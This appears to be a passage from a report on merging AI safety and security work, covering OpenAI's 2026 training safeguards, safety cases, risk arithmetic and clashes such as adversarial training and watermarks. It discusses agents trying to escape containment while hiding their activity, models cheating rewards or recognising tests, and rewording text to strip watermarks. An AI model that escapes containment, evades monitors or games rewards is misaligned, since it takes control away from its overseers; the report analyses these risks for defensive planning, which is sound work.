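The July break-in pushed OpenAI towards treating safety and security work together. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes alignment as making a model less likely to attempt something harmful, security measures as limiting what it can reach if it does, and monitoring as helping staff notice and respond.

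On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning built on the same three elements, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. For alignment training, developers would avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, they would use partly trained versions of their newest models to attack the test environment and find its gaps. For monitoring, they would keep records that agents can't alter, and set live alerts to pause the run automatically.

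OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring together, because how much a developer needs of one depends on the others. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

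Separate teams might get the overall risk wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents try to escape in one run in 1,000, that containment fails against one attempt in 100, and that the monitors miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, one run in a million ends in an unnoticed escape. But an agent that is trying to get out may look for a flaw in the containment and hide what it is doing. If containment then fails half the time and the monitors miss half the escapes, the figure is one run in 4,000. Each team's estimate could be accurate for ordinary agents, and the product would still be 250 times too low. Menon and Vidalis make the underlying point that safety engineers' backup systems protect less well against a malicious agent, because it targets them deliberately.

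The calculation requires a safety specialist's knowledge of how often models misbehave and a security specialist's suspicion about what happens next. It supports a joint argument, but the two specialists could make that argument together without belonging to one profession. The September proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

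### Where the aims clash

A developer sometimes has to give up some safety for security, or the reverse. Qi and colleagues' main example is adversarial training, which makes a model harder to attack but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to read 10,000 scans. Without adversarial training, the model misreads 3 per cent of unaltered scans and every scan that an attacker has altered. With it, the model misreads 5 per cent of unaltered scans and 40 per cent of altered ones. If nobody attacks, adversarial training adds 200 misreadings. It reduces the total only if attackers alter more than about 320 scans.

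A safety team that looked only at normal scans would reject the hardened model, and a security team that looked only at altered ones would insist on it. Somebody has to decide whether to use it, and that depends on the number of attacks, which Ladkin thinks engineers can't estimate.

Watermarks cause a different kind of conflict. A developer can put a hidden mark in text or images that a model produces, so that people can recognise them as machine-made. This works well enough when nobody tries to remove the mark, but perfect detection may be impossible against an attacker, who can reword a marked text until the mark disappears. Qi and colleagues say that policymakers write rules suited to ordinary use and then expect them to work against attackers. Watermarks are worth having as a safety measure, but they are a poor choice as the only defence against organised disinformation.

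The clashes that Menon and Vidalis collect come from the daily running of safety-critical systems.

- Security staff want to install a patch at once, while safety staff must first check that the new code hasn't made the system dangerous.
- After an intrusion, security staff may want to disconnect or shut down the affected machine. In a power station or a hospital, the sudden loss of that machine could cause the accident.
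- Security staff may let an attack continue for a while in order to learn from it, whereas safety staff see no benefit in letting harm continue.

Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, the use of several overlapping layers of protection, which both fields already practise. For instance, a hospital that delays a patch to test it can cut the unpatched machine's network access in the meantime.

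### Planned exchange, and the missing evidence

Some engineers keep the disciplines separate but schedule the contact between them. Johnson developed this approach at the University of York, and Zhao cites her earlier work on it with Tim Kelly. In their view, joint work is hard partly because the two communities differ in processes, information, language and professional philosophy. So each does its own analysis, and they meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange the information the other needs. For an email assistant, the security team might report that strangers can put text in front of the model, and the safety team might report which of the assistant's actions would do the most damage. Neither team has to learn the other's whole field, but somebody must know in advance what to exchange. OpenAI's leaders in July didn't know that the agents' message board mattered.

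No study found for this report measures whether separating or merging the fields leads to fewer accidents or successful attacks. Johnson came closest to testing this when she applied her framework to case studies and found that it had "some utility" for modelling how the two domains affect each other and for identifying organisational gaps. She calls the evaluation partial, and it covers the framework's usefulness to analysts, not what later happened to the systems.

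The other evidence is indirect. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that specialists in nuclear safety and nuclear security would benefit from working together more closely, but this is only a recommendation, and the field has long kept them apart. The medical device rules are an example of a safety framework that overlooked security, and the Hugging Face incident is an example of a company whose teams failed to combine their warnings. No one can observe what a different arrangement would have done in either case. OpenAI says that its new requirements give it greater confidence and slow its releases. Outsiders can see the slower releases, but the greater confidence is the company's own assessment.

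Researchers could test the question on a small scale by building several AI agents with known faults. Only attackers would trigger some of the faults, only ordinary users would trigger others, and both would trigger the rest. One group of reviewers would work as a single team, another as two teams that never speak, and a third as two teams with scheduled exchanges. Researchers could then compare how many faults each group finds in the same number of hours. This would show whether one arrangement works better in the experiment, but not whether its advantage would last in a large company with release deadlines.
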